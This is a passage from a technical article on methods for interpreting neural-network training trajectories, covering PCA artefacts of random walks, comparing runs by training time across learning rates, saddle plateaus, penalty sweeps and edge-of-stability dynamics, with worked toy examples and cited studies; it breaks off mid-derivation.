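3. For a long walk, the eigenvectors of that inverse are waves of the form cos(πkt/n), with eigenvalues 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], or about π²k²/n². The variance along the k-th component is the reciprocal, about n²/(π²k²).
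4. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so the k-th component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore carries about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the first twelve together 95%, even though the walk had no special direction at the start. If a training run were pure noise, we would still expect the plane of its first two components to hold about three quarters of its variance.

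The shape of the path is also predictable. At step t, the coordinate along the k-th component is proportional to (1/k)cos(πkt/n). The first coordinate moves once from one side to the other, while the second crosses over and returns. Since cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. This is a Lissajous curve, a curve in which each coordinate oscillates at its own frequency. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the prediction. The result also holds when variance differs between directions, and momentum does not change each component's share of the variance if the walk is long enough.

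They also added a bowl-shaped loss that pulls the walk towards a minimum. At first the walk behaves as if the bowl were absent, then it wanders at a roughly fixed distance from the minimum. This second stage begins soonest in the directions of high curvature, so after many steps the PCA mostly shows the directions with the least curvature, where the surface restrains the path least. This makes the shape of the surface harder to see.

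### How closely real training resembles a walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared these predictions with two trained models: a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, trained for 10,000 steps, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, trained for 150,000 steps without batch normalisation. They analysed separate windows from the start, middle and end of each run.

At first, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk. By the middle of training, its variance was spread more evenly over the components after the first, as in a walk that has settled around a minimum. The much larger ResNet-50 was closer to a random walk. The share of variance in each component matched the random-walk prediction, except that the first component's share was too large, especially at the end of training, as in a random walk with a steady drift. In the middle of training, its projected paths were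 almost identical to those of a random walk, apart from a slight outward turn at the ends of the parabola.

ResNet-50 reached 71% accuracy on validation images, so its training was clearly not a random walk. The comparison shows that a high share of variance in two components and a smooth curved path are poor evidence of directed movement, because a random walk produces both.

### Cutting the run short

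The second principal component of a random walk turns at the midpoint of whatever window the researcher analyses, even though nothing happened at that step. With 1,000 steps, the turn is at step 500. Cutting the run at step 600 moves the turn to step 300, and dropping the first 400 steps instead moves it to step 700.

Testing a turn in a real trajectory therefore takes little compute. The researcher removes the last part of the run, repeats the PCA on the remaining checkpoints and finds the step at which the path now turns. Redrawing the shortened path on the old plane is not enough, because that plane still depends on the removed checkpoints. The turn passes this test if it stays at the same step, and is an artefact of the method if it moves with the cut.

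A real change of direction stays at the same step when the window changes. Suppose a path runs straight for 400 steps and then continues at a right angle. The whole path lies in one plane, so PCA only rotates it, and the corner remains at step 400 for any window that includes some of both parts. The table uses the same eigenvalue calculation to compare this path with three kinds of random walk.

| Path | Turn with all 1,000 steps | Turn with the first 600 |
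|---|---|---|
| Random walk, equal steps, evenly spaced checkpoints | 500 | 300 |
| The same walk, checkpoints evenly spaced in the logarithm of the step | about 250 | about 155 |
| Random walk whose step length halves every 140 steps | about 150 | about 135 |
| Path with a real corner at step 400 | 400 | 400 |

The test can mislead for the walk with shrinking steps. Its turn is also an artefact, but cutting the last 400 steps moves the turn by only about 15 steps, because most of the movement happened early. This case is common because many training runs reduce the learning rate over time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the paths of both their models over all of training resembled a walk with exponentially shrinking steps. A turn that moves only slightly could therefore be real or an artefact, so it is better to try several cuts, including some that remove the start of the run.

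A picture that fails the test is no longer evidence of a transition at the original step, though another measurement may still show one there. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used another measurement in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their networks had to infer a linear rule from example pairs and predict the next value. When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the networks first approached a general method that also works for new rules, then specialised in the rules they had been trained on. In the PCA picture, their paths bent towards the general method and then turned away.

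Carroll and colleagues warn that such turning points can be Lissajous artefacts. They accepted theirs only because a separate measurement, the loss on new rules, was lowest where the second component turned. That minimum came at step 2,570 with 16 training rules and at step 14,700 with 128, although every run had 150,000 steps and the same checkpoint schedule. The loss on new rules involves no projection, so this is stronger evidence than the picture alone.

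### Building a random-walk null model

The 6/(π²k²) formula assumes equal steps, which real runs rarely have. A better null model is a random walk with the run's own step lengths. The researcher measures the distances between consecutive checkpoints, takes random steps of those lengths in a space of the same dimension, and applies PCA to the result. When there are far more weights than checkpoints, the researcher can skip the simulation and calculate the matrix of dot products from the measured lengths. The dot product of positions i and j is the sum of the squared step lengths up to the smaller of i and j.

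Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, show why the comparison with a random walk matters. They optimised a single input vector until a language model with fixed weights reproduced a given text exactly, then lengthened the text by one token and continued from the same vector. The successive vectors form a trajectory through a space of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. Between 30 and 100 components held 99% of a trajectory's variance, which is few for a space of that size, but a random walk with equal steps also needs only about 60.

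The averages for individual models fall on both sides of that figure. Llama-3.1-8B's trajectories needed 82.8 components, so they were less concentrated than an equal-step walk. The smaller models' trajectories needed 50.1 components for Pythia-1.4b, 33.2 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 30.8 for Gemma-3-4b. An equal-step walk is only a rough baseline, and a null model built from each trajectory's own step lengths would be fairer. Still, a trajectory can have few dimensions compared with the space it moves through without having fewer than a random walk would.

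A null model for the position of a turn should also keep the step lengths in their original order, because shuffling them would remove any tendency for steps to shrink over time. Keeping the order deals with the ambiguous case in the table.

### One plane for every learning rate

If a researcher trains at three learning rates and plots each run on its own PCA axes, similar curves do not show that the runs visited the same region. Two unrelated random walks would also give matching parabolas, although their PCA planes are almost at right angles to each other.

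The remedy is to compute one plane and project every run onto it. Carroll and colleagues did this by pooling the checkpoints of all their networks. They applied PCA to the networks' outputs on 512 fixed input sequences instead of the weights, so two networks that compute the same function occupy the same point even if their weights differ. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same kind of pooling for the predictions of linear models trained from many random starts. Pooling works equally well for runs that differ only in learning rate.

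A plane fitted to several runs together can misrepresent some of them. Runs with a high learning rate usually travel further, so they contribute more variance and largely determine the plane. A run with a low learning rate may look nearly stationary because most of its movement is in other directions. The share of variance inside the plane should therefore be reported separately for each run. Checkpoints should also be matched by training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so that 100 steps at η = 0.1 correspond to 1,000 steps at η = 0.01.

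There may be no single plane that suits all the runs. Tarasov and colleagues found that runs with the same starting point but different learning rates reached equally good solutions that were far apart and nearly orthogonal. They therefore describe the low-dimensional trajectory as a property of the optimisation path, and the set of good solutions as wide and high-dimensional. The low-dimensional trajectory thus supports a run claim but not a surface claim.

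### What the plane leaves out

A checkpoint usually lies off the plane, so its position is θₜ = θ_c + xu + yv + r, where r is the part that the picture omits. The contours show the loss at the projected point, which can differ from the loss of the actual network. For this reason, Moustafa and colleagues prefer flat contour plots to pictures that draw the path on a three-dimensional surface.

Even a small r can matter, because near a minimum, an omitted displacement of length ‖r‖ in a direction with curvature λ adds about ½λ‖r‖² to the loss. If λ is 100 and ‖r‖ is 0.1, the difference is 0.5, which is often more than the contours span. PCA is likely to omit these high-curvature directions because the path moves little along them. In one picture by Tarasov and colleagues, the region of near-perfect reconstruction shrinks as the text gets longer, but the plane holds only 65.7% of the variance,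 less than the 76% expected for a random walk. The shrinkage may be real, but the picture shows it only in that plane.

The simplest check is to compute the true loss at every checkpoint and compare it with the contour value beneath the plotted point. Another is to measure the loss along the actual path, as Memmesheimer and Klos did for two kinds of spiking neuron. In the standard kind, a tiny change in a weight can create or remove a pulse, which makes the loss jump, while in the other kind pulse times change continuously. The pictures looked more fragmented for the standard neurons, but each network had its own plane, so the pictures alone were not a fair comparison. Along the actual updates, 90% of the steps that should have lowered the loss did so with the continuous neurons, against 75% for the best network of standard neurons. These figures don't depend on any plane, and they also support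 the conclusion that the loss is more fragmented for standard neurons.

The directions in which the weights move most may also explain behaviour poorly. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, split the recorded updates of a small language model, Pythia-70M, into 50 directions called modes. The five modes with the most movement accounted for little of the change in the model's outputs (R² = 0.134, where 1 is perfect). The five with the largest effect on the outputs accounted for much more (R² = 0.728). A plane chosen only for movement could therefore miss most of what the model learned.

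### Repeating the picture with random directions

Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) used random directions to check PCA in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes*. They studied reinforcement learning in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their long-term cost. One critic came from a controller that learned to balance a pole on a cart, and the other from a controller that failed to stabilise a spacecraft. Two principal components accounted for 95.6% of the variance in the cart-pole critic's weights and 90.1% in the spacecraft critic's.

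For the cart-pole system, the PCA picture showed a single tilted surface with the path running down it. The plane of two random directions also showed a single slope, though a gentler one, and the path still descended almost steadily. For the spacecraft, the PCA picture showed two peaks and two bowls, while the random plane showed a shallow arch on which the path made a loop. Liu, Guo and Gill conclude that the interpretation does not depend on the projection, since both spacecraft pictures show a difficult surface with little descent.

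That conclusion is convincing for the cart-pole system and less so for the spacecraft. The peaks and bowls disappeared, leaving a general impression of difficulty. The check also used only one random pair of directions for each system, and several pairs would show how much the pictures vary. It is more informative for the cart-pole critic than it would be for a large network, because the critic has only a few dozen weights and a random plane therefore captures a visible part of the path. With so few weights, the 61% figure for a random walk's first component does not strictly apply, so the null model would have to be simulated in a space with the same number of dimensions.

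Nonlinear methods also produce artefacts. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) plots Pythia's pretraining with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together. Part of one trajectory formed a spiral. After comparing plots at several values of t-SNE's perplexity setting, the paper treats the spiral as mainly an artefact of the visualisation.

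### Changing the checkpoint spacing

PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so a stretch of training with many checkpoints has more influence on the plane. Researchers often save checkpoints more densely early in training, when the loss changes quickly. In the table above, this alone moves the turn of a random walk from step 500 to about step 250.

Repeating the analysis with only every second, fifth or tenth checkpoint, and comparing even with logarithmic spacing, tests whether the picture depends on which checkpoints are used. Carroll and colleagues had 2,203 checkpoints, some spaced evenly and some logarithmically. The logarithmic ones alone gave nearly the same picture as the full set, but the evenly spaced ones gave a fairly different one. The logarithmic picture may still be more useful, since it covers the early changes in more detail, but its axes depend partly on the checkpoint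 spacing.

Honarvar ran a more quantitative version on five small transformers, each trained for 100,000 steps to complete repeated patterns. He varied the spacing from 1,000 steps to 100 and measured concentration, the number of modes needed to account for 90% of the total squared contribution to the output change. He also measured how closely the subspace spanned by the five leading modes matched the one found with 100-step spacing, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

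| Checkpoint spacing | Modes needed for 90% | Overlap with the 100-step subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3.0 | 1 |
| 200 steps | 2.2 | 0.850 |
| 500 steps | 2.0 | 0.743 |
| 1,000 steps | 2.0 | 0.527 |

The number of dominant modes rose by only one when the checkpoints became ten times denser, so the finding that a few modes dominate is fairly stable over this range. The modes themselves are less stable. Their overlap of 0.527 is far above the 0.0004 or so expected by chance for five directions among some 13,000 weights, but roughly half of the subspace has changed. It is therefore safer to claim that a few directions carry most of the change than to claim which directions they are.

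Honarvar also tested whether the leading modes matter for learning, which no picture can show. On a version of the same task, he restarted training from the same initial weights and removed the leading mode from every gradient. Accuracy on unseen sequences at step 7,000 fell from 95.7% to 29.8%. Removing a mode with similar movement but less effect on the outputs left it at 89.1%. The modes came from a completed run with the same initial weights, so the result applies only to those weights and that task, but it is direct evidence that training in that case depended on a particular direction.

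## Whether a sudden change happens at every learning rate

Lines and planes through the loss landscape show where a run went, but a sudden drop in the loss also has a time, usually measured in steps. A run with a smaller learning rate needs more steps to travel the same distance, so a drop at step 700 in one run and at step 7,000 in another may be the same event. To check, researchers have to compare the runs by training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

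### Training time

As the learning rate η shrinks, the zigzag of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve that obeys

dθ/ds = −∇L(θ)

Researchers call this limit gradient flow. Here s is training time, which equals ηt after t steps at a fixed learning rate η. The learning rate does not appear in the equation, so the path depends only on the loss surface and the starting weights.

If the loss surface alone causes a transition, runs from the same starting point should go through it at the same training time and the same loss once the step size η is small enough. If the step size causes it, the transition should keep moving in training time as η falls, or disappear.

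On the toy surface L(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)², one can work out the timing exactly. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and their product z = ab follows

dz/ds = 2z(1 − z)

While z is small it grows by a factor of about e² per unit of training time, but it is still too small to affect the loss visibly. It reaches one half at

s = ½ ln((1 − z₀)/z₀)

where z₀ is the starting product. From a = b = 0.001, z₀ is one millionth and s is 6.9. By then the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125. Gradient descent from the same start gives the following times.

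| η | First step with ab ≥ ½ | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 694 | 6.94 |
| 0.001 | 6,911 | 6.911 |
| Gradient flow | – | 6.908 |

The times approach 6.908 as η decreases. Below η = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in η shrinks the remaining gap about tenfold, which shows that the runs are close to the limit.

The same runs look quite different when plotted against steps. At step 694, the run at η = 0.01 is halfway through its transition. The run at η = 0.001 has reached a training time of only 0.69, its product is 0.000004 and its loss is still 0.5. Someone comparing the runs by step would conclude that the lower learning rate had delayed the transition tenfold. If both runs had stopped at step 1,000, the lower rate would seem to have prevented the transition.

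The false plateau from (2, 0) at η = 0.5 fails the test, as it should. The loss first falls below 0.125 at training time 1.5, compared with time 0.2 at η = 0.1 and time 0.17 under gradient flow.

A transition that passes the test does not depend on the step size, but its timing can still depend heavily on the initialisation. For example, starting from a = b = 0.1, the product reaches one half at a training time of 2.3 instead of 6.9.

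### Long plateaus near saddles

The toy plateau is the simplest case of saddle-to-saddle learning, in which training slows near each saddle and then moves quickly to the next. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied it in networks that only multiply the input by several weight matrices. With very small initial weights, such a network starts near the saddle where every matrix is zero. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that it then passes saddles at which the combined matrix has rank 1, rank 2 and so on, where the rank is the number of independent directions the network has learned. Consistent with this, a four-layer network learning a rank-3 matrix had three plateaus. They proved only the first move, from the origin to a rank-one saddle, and for networks with more than three layers they proved only that it happens with probability at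 least one half.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, carry the idea over to nonlinear networks. When all the weights are close to zero, the output of many kinds of layer, including convolutions and attention, is approximately quadratic in the weights. For suitable data, the strength z of each feature then follows its own equation, dz/ds = (r − Cz)z. Here r is the feature's initial growth rate and r/C its final strength, and it reaches half that strength at about

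s = (1/r) ln(r/(Cz₀))

Setting r = C = 2 gives the toy surface and the same time of 6.9. A second feature with r = C = 1 and the same start would take 13.8, so the loss of a network that had to learn both would drop twice, with a plateau in between. With many features at closely spaced times, the drops merge into a smooth power law, so a loss curve without visible steps can still consist of many small transitions. In the experiments, the quadratic approximation worked well with small initial weights but visibly failed when the weights were 20 times larger.

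The length of the first plateau also depends on how many layers start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activations. They start the first k layers at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. The training time needed to escape then behaves as follows:

- with one small layer, it does not grow as ε shrinks;
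- with two, it grows like ln(1/ε);
- with three or more, it grows like 1/ε^(k−2).

In each case, the plateau's length is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets. The toy surface has two small layers, so halving its starting weights lengthens the plateau only from 6.9 to 7.6. Adding a third weight makes the loss ½(1 − abc)². Starting the weights at 0.001 then gives a plateau of about 1,000, and halving the starting weights doubles that length. The theorem covers only gradient flow and the first escape, but the predictions also held for gradient descent and SGD in experiments on real images.

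These formulas allow a stricter test. Measuring plateau length in training time should remove the effect of the learning rate but leave the effect of the initial scale, and the theory predicts how large that effect is. A plateau whose length varies with the initial scale as predicted is much better evidence for a saddle than one that merely persists at several learning rates.

That extra evidence is needed because a plateau can pass the learning-rate test even when there is no saddle. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, point out that existing theories disagree about what causes plateaus. In one theory, a very wide network behaves like a linear model, whose squared loss forms a bowl with no saddles. Plateaus then come from large differences in curvature between directions. For example, the loss e^(−s) + e^(−s/1000) has two drops when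 plotted against the logarithm of training time, and they occur at the same training times for every small η. On a fixed bowl, shrinking the initial weights towards zero would not lengthen the plateaus without limit.

### Networks that drop together

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tested a related rescaling on realistic networks. They subtracted each network's initial output, so that its output started at zero, and divided the result by a constant γ, the feature learning strength. The larger γ is, the further the weights must move before the output matches the targets. When γ was well above 1, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped, sometimes in several stages. This happened in simple feed-forward networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The networks' internal representations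 were already aligning with the task during the plateau, so the networks were learning even while the loss was flat.

Dividing the output by γ also makes the early gradients γ times smaller. Atanasov and colleagues therefore measured time as

τ = ηt/γ

and set the learning rate in proportion to γ^(2/D), where D is the number of weight matrices. With four matrices, raising γ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the learning rate by 10, and the first drop should then take 10 times as many steps. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the first drops of networks with different large γ lined up when plotted against τ.

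A model with one repeated weight accounts for both scalings. Its loss is ½((w^D − 1)/γ − 1)², and w starts at 1. Early in training, w grows by about ηDw^(D−1)/γ per step, so η, γ and the number of steps affect this growth only through τ. At the minimum, w is about γ^(1/D) and the curvature is proportional to γ^(−2/D), so the largest stable learning rate grows like γ^(2/D). With three or more matrices, the model leaves its plateau at a roughly fixed τ. With two, the τ at which it leaves grows only as ln γ, so the drops line up approximately.

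This is good evidence that the drops follow from the gradient's size near the start, but the experiment doesn't vary the learning rate alone, because changing γ also changes the loss surface. Since η rises in step with the largest stable rate, every run stays about equally close to instability, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect of that closeness. The first plateau also ended as sharpness rose to about 2/η, which depends on the learning rate. Fixing γ and lowering only η would separate these causes.

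The agreement in τ also applies only to early training at large γ. The networks were vision models trained with SGD on fresh or heavily altered images at each step, so the result may not carry over to repeated data. Noise is a less likely cause of the drops, because changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate left the average loss curve almost unchanged.

### Choosing the range of a sweep

A sweep has to include learning rates low enough for gradient flow to approximate training fairly well. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, 2024) uses three regimes from Kodryan's earlier work that help to locate these rates. At low rates, training converges to a minimum. At medium rates, it reaches a chaotic equilibrium, in which the loss fluctuates around some level without converging. At high rates, it diverges, and accuracy is no better than guessing.

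Only learning rates at which training converges can properly test the prediction. If the loss fluctuates around 0.3, a transition that normally begins at a loss of 0.1 cannot appear, so we can infer little about the loss surface from its absence.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that, among the learning rates at which training converged, higher ones gave better test accuracy. When they raised the rate after a network had converged, the network could leave its minimum and settle in a different one. Runs can therefore all converge and still be some way from the gradient-flow limit.

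A reasonable procedure is to find the highest learning rate that converges, then test at least three lower rates, each about a third of the one before. The sweep can stop when the training time at which the transition occurs changes little between rates and the changes shrink with η. Every run must cover the same training time. Rounding error limits how low the rate can go. Atanasov and colleagues needed double-precision arithmetic for some runs because their weight updates were close to the smallest change that single precision can record.

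Medium rates are still worth including if the claim concerns ordinary practice, since most learning-rate schedules start there. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that this regime has two parts. After training just above the convergence threshold, continuing at any low rate led to similar solutions joined by low-error straight lines, whereas after training at higher medium rates, the solutions depended on the later rate and lay further apart. Testing only one medium rate could therefore be misleading.

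Normalisation layers make the network's output independent of the size of many weights. As those weights grow, a step of the same length changes their direction less, so the effective learning rate falls even though η is fixed. Sadrtdinov and colleagues prevented this by holding the overall length of the weights constant. In plain gradient descent, each step adds η²‖∇L‖² to the squared length of such weights. Over a fixed training time, the total growth is roughly proportional to η, so the effect should shrink as η is reduced.

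### Momentum, Adam, weight decay and schedules

Most training recipes include features that break the relation s = ηt. Some of these features require only a corrected formula, while others require a different comparison.

With momentum μ, each gradient eventually moves the weights by a total of η/(1 − μ) times the gradient, so the corrected training time is ηt/(1 − μ). This correction is accurate only at low learning rates. Near the toy saddle with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, it predicts growth of about 10% per step, but the actual growth is 6.5%. At η = 0.001, it predicts 1% and the actual growth is 0.92%. A sweep with momentum may therefore have to include lower learning rates than one without it.

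Changing the optimiser leaves the saddle in place but can change whether it delays training. Adam can shorten the plateau because its steps stay about η long even where the gradient is tiny. A simplified version that uses only the gradient's sign crosses ab = ½ on the toy surface after 71 steps at η = 0.01, a training time of 0.71 instead of 6.9, with no long plateau. Atanasov and colleagues also find that sign-based descent leaves the initial saddle almost at once in their model.

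Adam runs should therefore be compared with other Adam runs. Adam's running averages of recent gradients also cover a fixed number of steps, which is a shorter training time at a lower learning rate. Keeping their span fixed in training time requires reducing 1 minus each averaging coefficient in proportion to η.

Weight decay doesn't interfere with the rescaling if each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to η times a fixed coefficient, since it then acts as a fixed penalty in the loss. But if each step shrinks them by a fixed fraction, lowering η makes the penalty stronger relative to the loss. With a fraction of 0.001 per step, the coefficient is 0.1 at η = 0.01 and 1 at η = 0.001. On the toy surface, a coefficient of 1 is just enough to stop the product from growing. The transition therefore disappears at the lower rate because the penalty is stronger, which could be mistaken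 for proof that the learning rate itself caused the transition.

For warmup and other schedules, training time is the sum of the learning rates used at each step. If η rises evenly to 0.01 over the first 500 steps, the toy transition comes at about step 940 instead of 694, but at nearly the same training time. When the peak rate is lowered, stretching the whole schedule by the same factor keeps the training time covered by warmup and decay unchanged. Atanasov and colleagues found that warmup followed by decay did not change how the usable learning rates scaled with γ, but this does not show that individual drops keep their timing.

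No single rescaling works if layers have different learning rates. In the two-layer networks that Berthier and colleagues analyse, the ratio between the two layers' step sizes controls the plateaus. When the second layer learns much faster, the network learns the polynomial parts of the target one after another, and the time each part takes depends on a different power of that ratio. Lowering only one layer's rate therefore changes the spacing of the drops in loss as well as their timing. Researchers should lower all the rates together and study the ratio separately.

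With SGD, lowering η at a fixed batch size also reduces the effect of gradient noise over a given training time. A second sweep that reduces the batch size in proportion to η keeps this effect roughly constant. Comparing the two sweeps shows whether the noise matters.

Two optimisers with no common time scale can still be compared at equal training loss, or by the order in which they learn different parts of the task. On the toy surface, gradient descent and sign-based descent starting from equal small weights both pass near (0.71, 0.71) at a loss of 0.125. Such a comparison cannot establish that a change was sudden, because suddenness depends on the time scale.

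### Varying a penalty instead

Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, avoid the problem of timing by varying an L2 penalty on large weights. They minimise

E(θ) + β‖θ‖²

where E is the ordinary loss, which they call the error, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Starting from a trained network, they raise β slightly, train until convergence, and repeat. A transition is then a jump in the error at some value of β, so the number of steps between jumps does not matter.

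On the toy surface with two equal weights, the best product ab is 1 − 2β, which falls smoothly to zero at β = 0.5. With three weights and the error ½(1 − abc)², the best product falls gradually to 0.5 at β ≈ 0.198. Beyond that point, setting all weights to zero is better, so the error of the best solution jumps from 0.125 to 0.5.

Ersoy and colleagues attribute such jumps to saddles. Where the error curves downwards in some direction, adding the penalty can leave two minima with a saddle between them. As β rises, the minimum closer to the origin becomes the lower one, and the network eventually moves there.

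They tested this on MNIST with a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained with Adam. As β increased, the error made five pronounced jumps, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Three networks that started from different minima gave indistinguishable curves, with jumps at the same distances from the origin. Near the fourth jump, one of the measured curvatures of the error turned negative, as the explanation requires. The jumps also looked the same at learning rates of 0.0015 and 0.015, and rates from 0.0005 to 0.05 gave qualitatively similar results.

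The penalty sweep provides evidence that a learning-rate sweep cannot, because it compares networks after they have converged. A jump is therefore unlikely to come from a run that had too little time to leave a plateau. The sweep also allows a change of endpoint, since the penalty can pull the weights towards any chosen point instead of the origin. When Ersoy and colleagues pulled them towards a point near the fourth jump, the main pattern of transitions remained.

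The optimiser can still affect where a jump occurs. In the three-weight example, the zero solution becomes better at β ≈ 0.198, but the other minimum does not disappear until β ≈ 0.236. Gradient descent with small steps stays in that minimum until it disappears, while a noisier optimiser may leave earlier. Ersoy and colleagues note that jumps typically occur after the point of equal loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, algorithm and initialisation. Their matching curves suggest that this effect was small in their network, at least at the β spacing they used.

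Their procedure only raises β, so a sweep that lowers it would be a useful addition. In the three-weight example, the zero solution remains a local minimum for every positive β, so a run that starts there and lowers β can stay at zero long after a better solution exists. A gap between the β values at which the upward and downward sweeps jump would be direct evidence of two competing minima, and its width would show how much the result depends on the run's history.

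The evidence so far comes from one small type of network on an easy dataset. Ersoy and colleagues expect similar transitions in convolutional networks and transformers but have not tested this. They also leave open how the path a network follows as the penalty rises relates to its path during ordinary training. A network may lose a digit at a certain β without having learned that digit suddenly. The five jumps are therefore evidence about the penalised loss surface, but they do not yet explain drops in an ordinary training curve.

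## Curvature, spikes and loss drops that the learning rate produces

Comparing runs by training time corrects for smaller steps taking longer to cover the same distance, but not for the learning rate's other effects. The learning rate also limits how sharply curved a region training can settle in, and it can make the loss spike or drop when the network has learned little or nothing new.

### The stability threshold

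Consider the loss ½λx², a bowl with curvature λ. Its gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

The distance to the minimum shrinks if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. If λ is larger, x changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows without limit. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether gradient descent is stable.

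On the toy surface ½(1 − ab)², the sharpness a² + b² is 2 at the minimum (1, 1) and 4.25 at the minimum (2, ½). Both minima are stable at η = 0.4, where the threshold 2/η is 5, but only (1, 1) is stable at η = 0.5, where the threshold is 4. Two runs started near the sharper minimum, at (2, 0.55), show the difference.

| η | Threshold 2/η | Loss at start | Highest loss afterwards | Settles near | Sharpness there |
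|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.002 | (1.98, 0.50) | 4.19 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.020 (step 11) | (1.86, 0.54) | 3.76 |

At η = 0.5, the loss rises to four times its initial value, then falls as the run settles at a flatter minimum. On this surface, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², and the sharpness at a minimum is √((a² − b²)² + 4). The run stops diverging because each swing across the valley moves it towards flatter minima, and larger swings move it further. Under gradient flow, a² − b² never changes, so the run would have stayed beside the minimum where it started.

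Kamber and Parhi (*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, 2025) tested the threshold on a larger problem. They derived an exact formula for the sharpness of every minimum when a product of matrices has to match a target matrix. Then, for a product of three matrices, they started gradient descent within 10⁻¹² of a minimum, displaced in the steepest direction. The run converged when η was at or below 2/λ and left that minimum when η was larger.

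### Sharpness that stops at the threshold

In many neural networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes it in a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, with all of that data used at every step. The learning rate was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. Sharpness reached it around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction, the loss rose, the sharpness fell below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated, but the loss still fell over the long run.

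A plot of sharpness from this run would show a rise and then a plateau. The learning rate determines the height of the plateau, which we would expect to be 400 at η = 0.005. The plateau could be mistaken for the network entering a region of constant curvature.

To check whether a plateau in sharpness comes from the learning rate, a researcher can train at several learning rates and plot η times the sharpness. If the curves all level off near 2, the plateau reflects the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues note that gradient descent stays close to gradient flow until it reaches this threshold, so before the plateau, the sharpness curves should coincide when plotted against training time (η times the number of steps). If they do, the loss surface gets sharper along the gradient flow path, although nobody has yet explained why.

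The edge of stability has two precursors from 2020. Lewkowycz and colleagues described the catapult effect, in which training starts with a learning rate above the threshold, the loss rises as the weights leave a sharp region, and training then converges in a flatter one. The toy run at η = 0.5 is a small example. Jastrzebski and colleagues introduced the break-even point for SGD, a point early in training after which the learning rate and batch size limit the curvature and the gradient noise. According to Cohen and colleagues, the edge of stability resembles a series of small catapults when only one direction is unstable.

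The 2/λ threshold is less exact at the start of a run. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, cite earlier work on networks whose sharpness was falling, in which the loss did not rise until the learning rate was as high as 40/λ. An initial learning rate above 2/λ therefore does not by itself show that a catapult occurred. A better test is to repeat the run below the threshold and check whether the spike disappears and the run ends in a sharper region.

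### Separating oscillation from drift

At the edge of stability, the weights move back and forth across a valley while drifting slowly along it. A real change in what the network is learning should appear in the drift. Cohen and colleagues model the drift with a differential equation they call a central flow.

Suppose the weights are at w̄ + xu, where w̄ is their local average, u is the steepest direction and x is the current displacement. The gradient there is approximately

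∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xλu + ½x²∇λ(w̄)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the average position. The second makes the weights swing, and cancels over time because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The third does not cancel, because x² is never negative, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged path follows

dw/ds = −[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇λ(w)]

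Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η:

σ² = 2⟨∇λ, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇λ‖²

The numerator measures how quickly sharpness would rise under gradient flow, so σ² is the amount of oscillation needed to cancel that rise. A more general version handles several unstable directions at once. In the vision transformer, a second direction became unstable around step 3,600.

The derivation is informal, but Cohen and colleagues tested its predictions. The central flow stayed close to the vision transformer's weights, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The central flow also correctly predicted the average size of the oscillations. The loss along it falls steadily, even when the measured loss goes up and down. Oscillation accounts for the difference between the two losses, which is about ½λσ², or σ²/η at the threshold. A spike that appears only in the measured loss therefore comes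 from oscillation, and a drop that also appears along the flow is a change in the drift.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, use a simpler description. They treat two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod and follow its centre and half-length:

w̄ₜ = (wₜ₊₁ + wₜ)/2 and δₜ = (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)/2

The centre moves according to the average gradient at the two ends. For a bowl with curvature λ, the squared half-length Σ obeys

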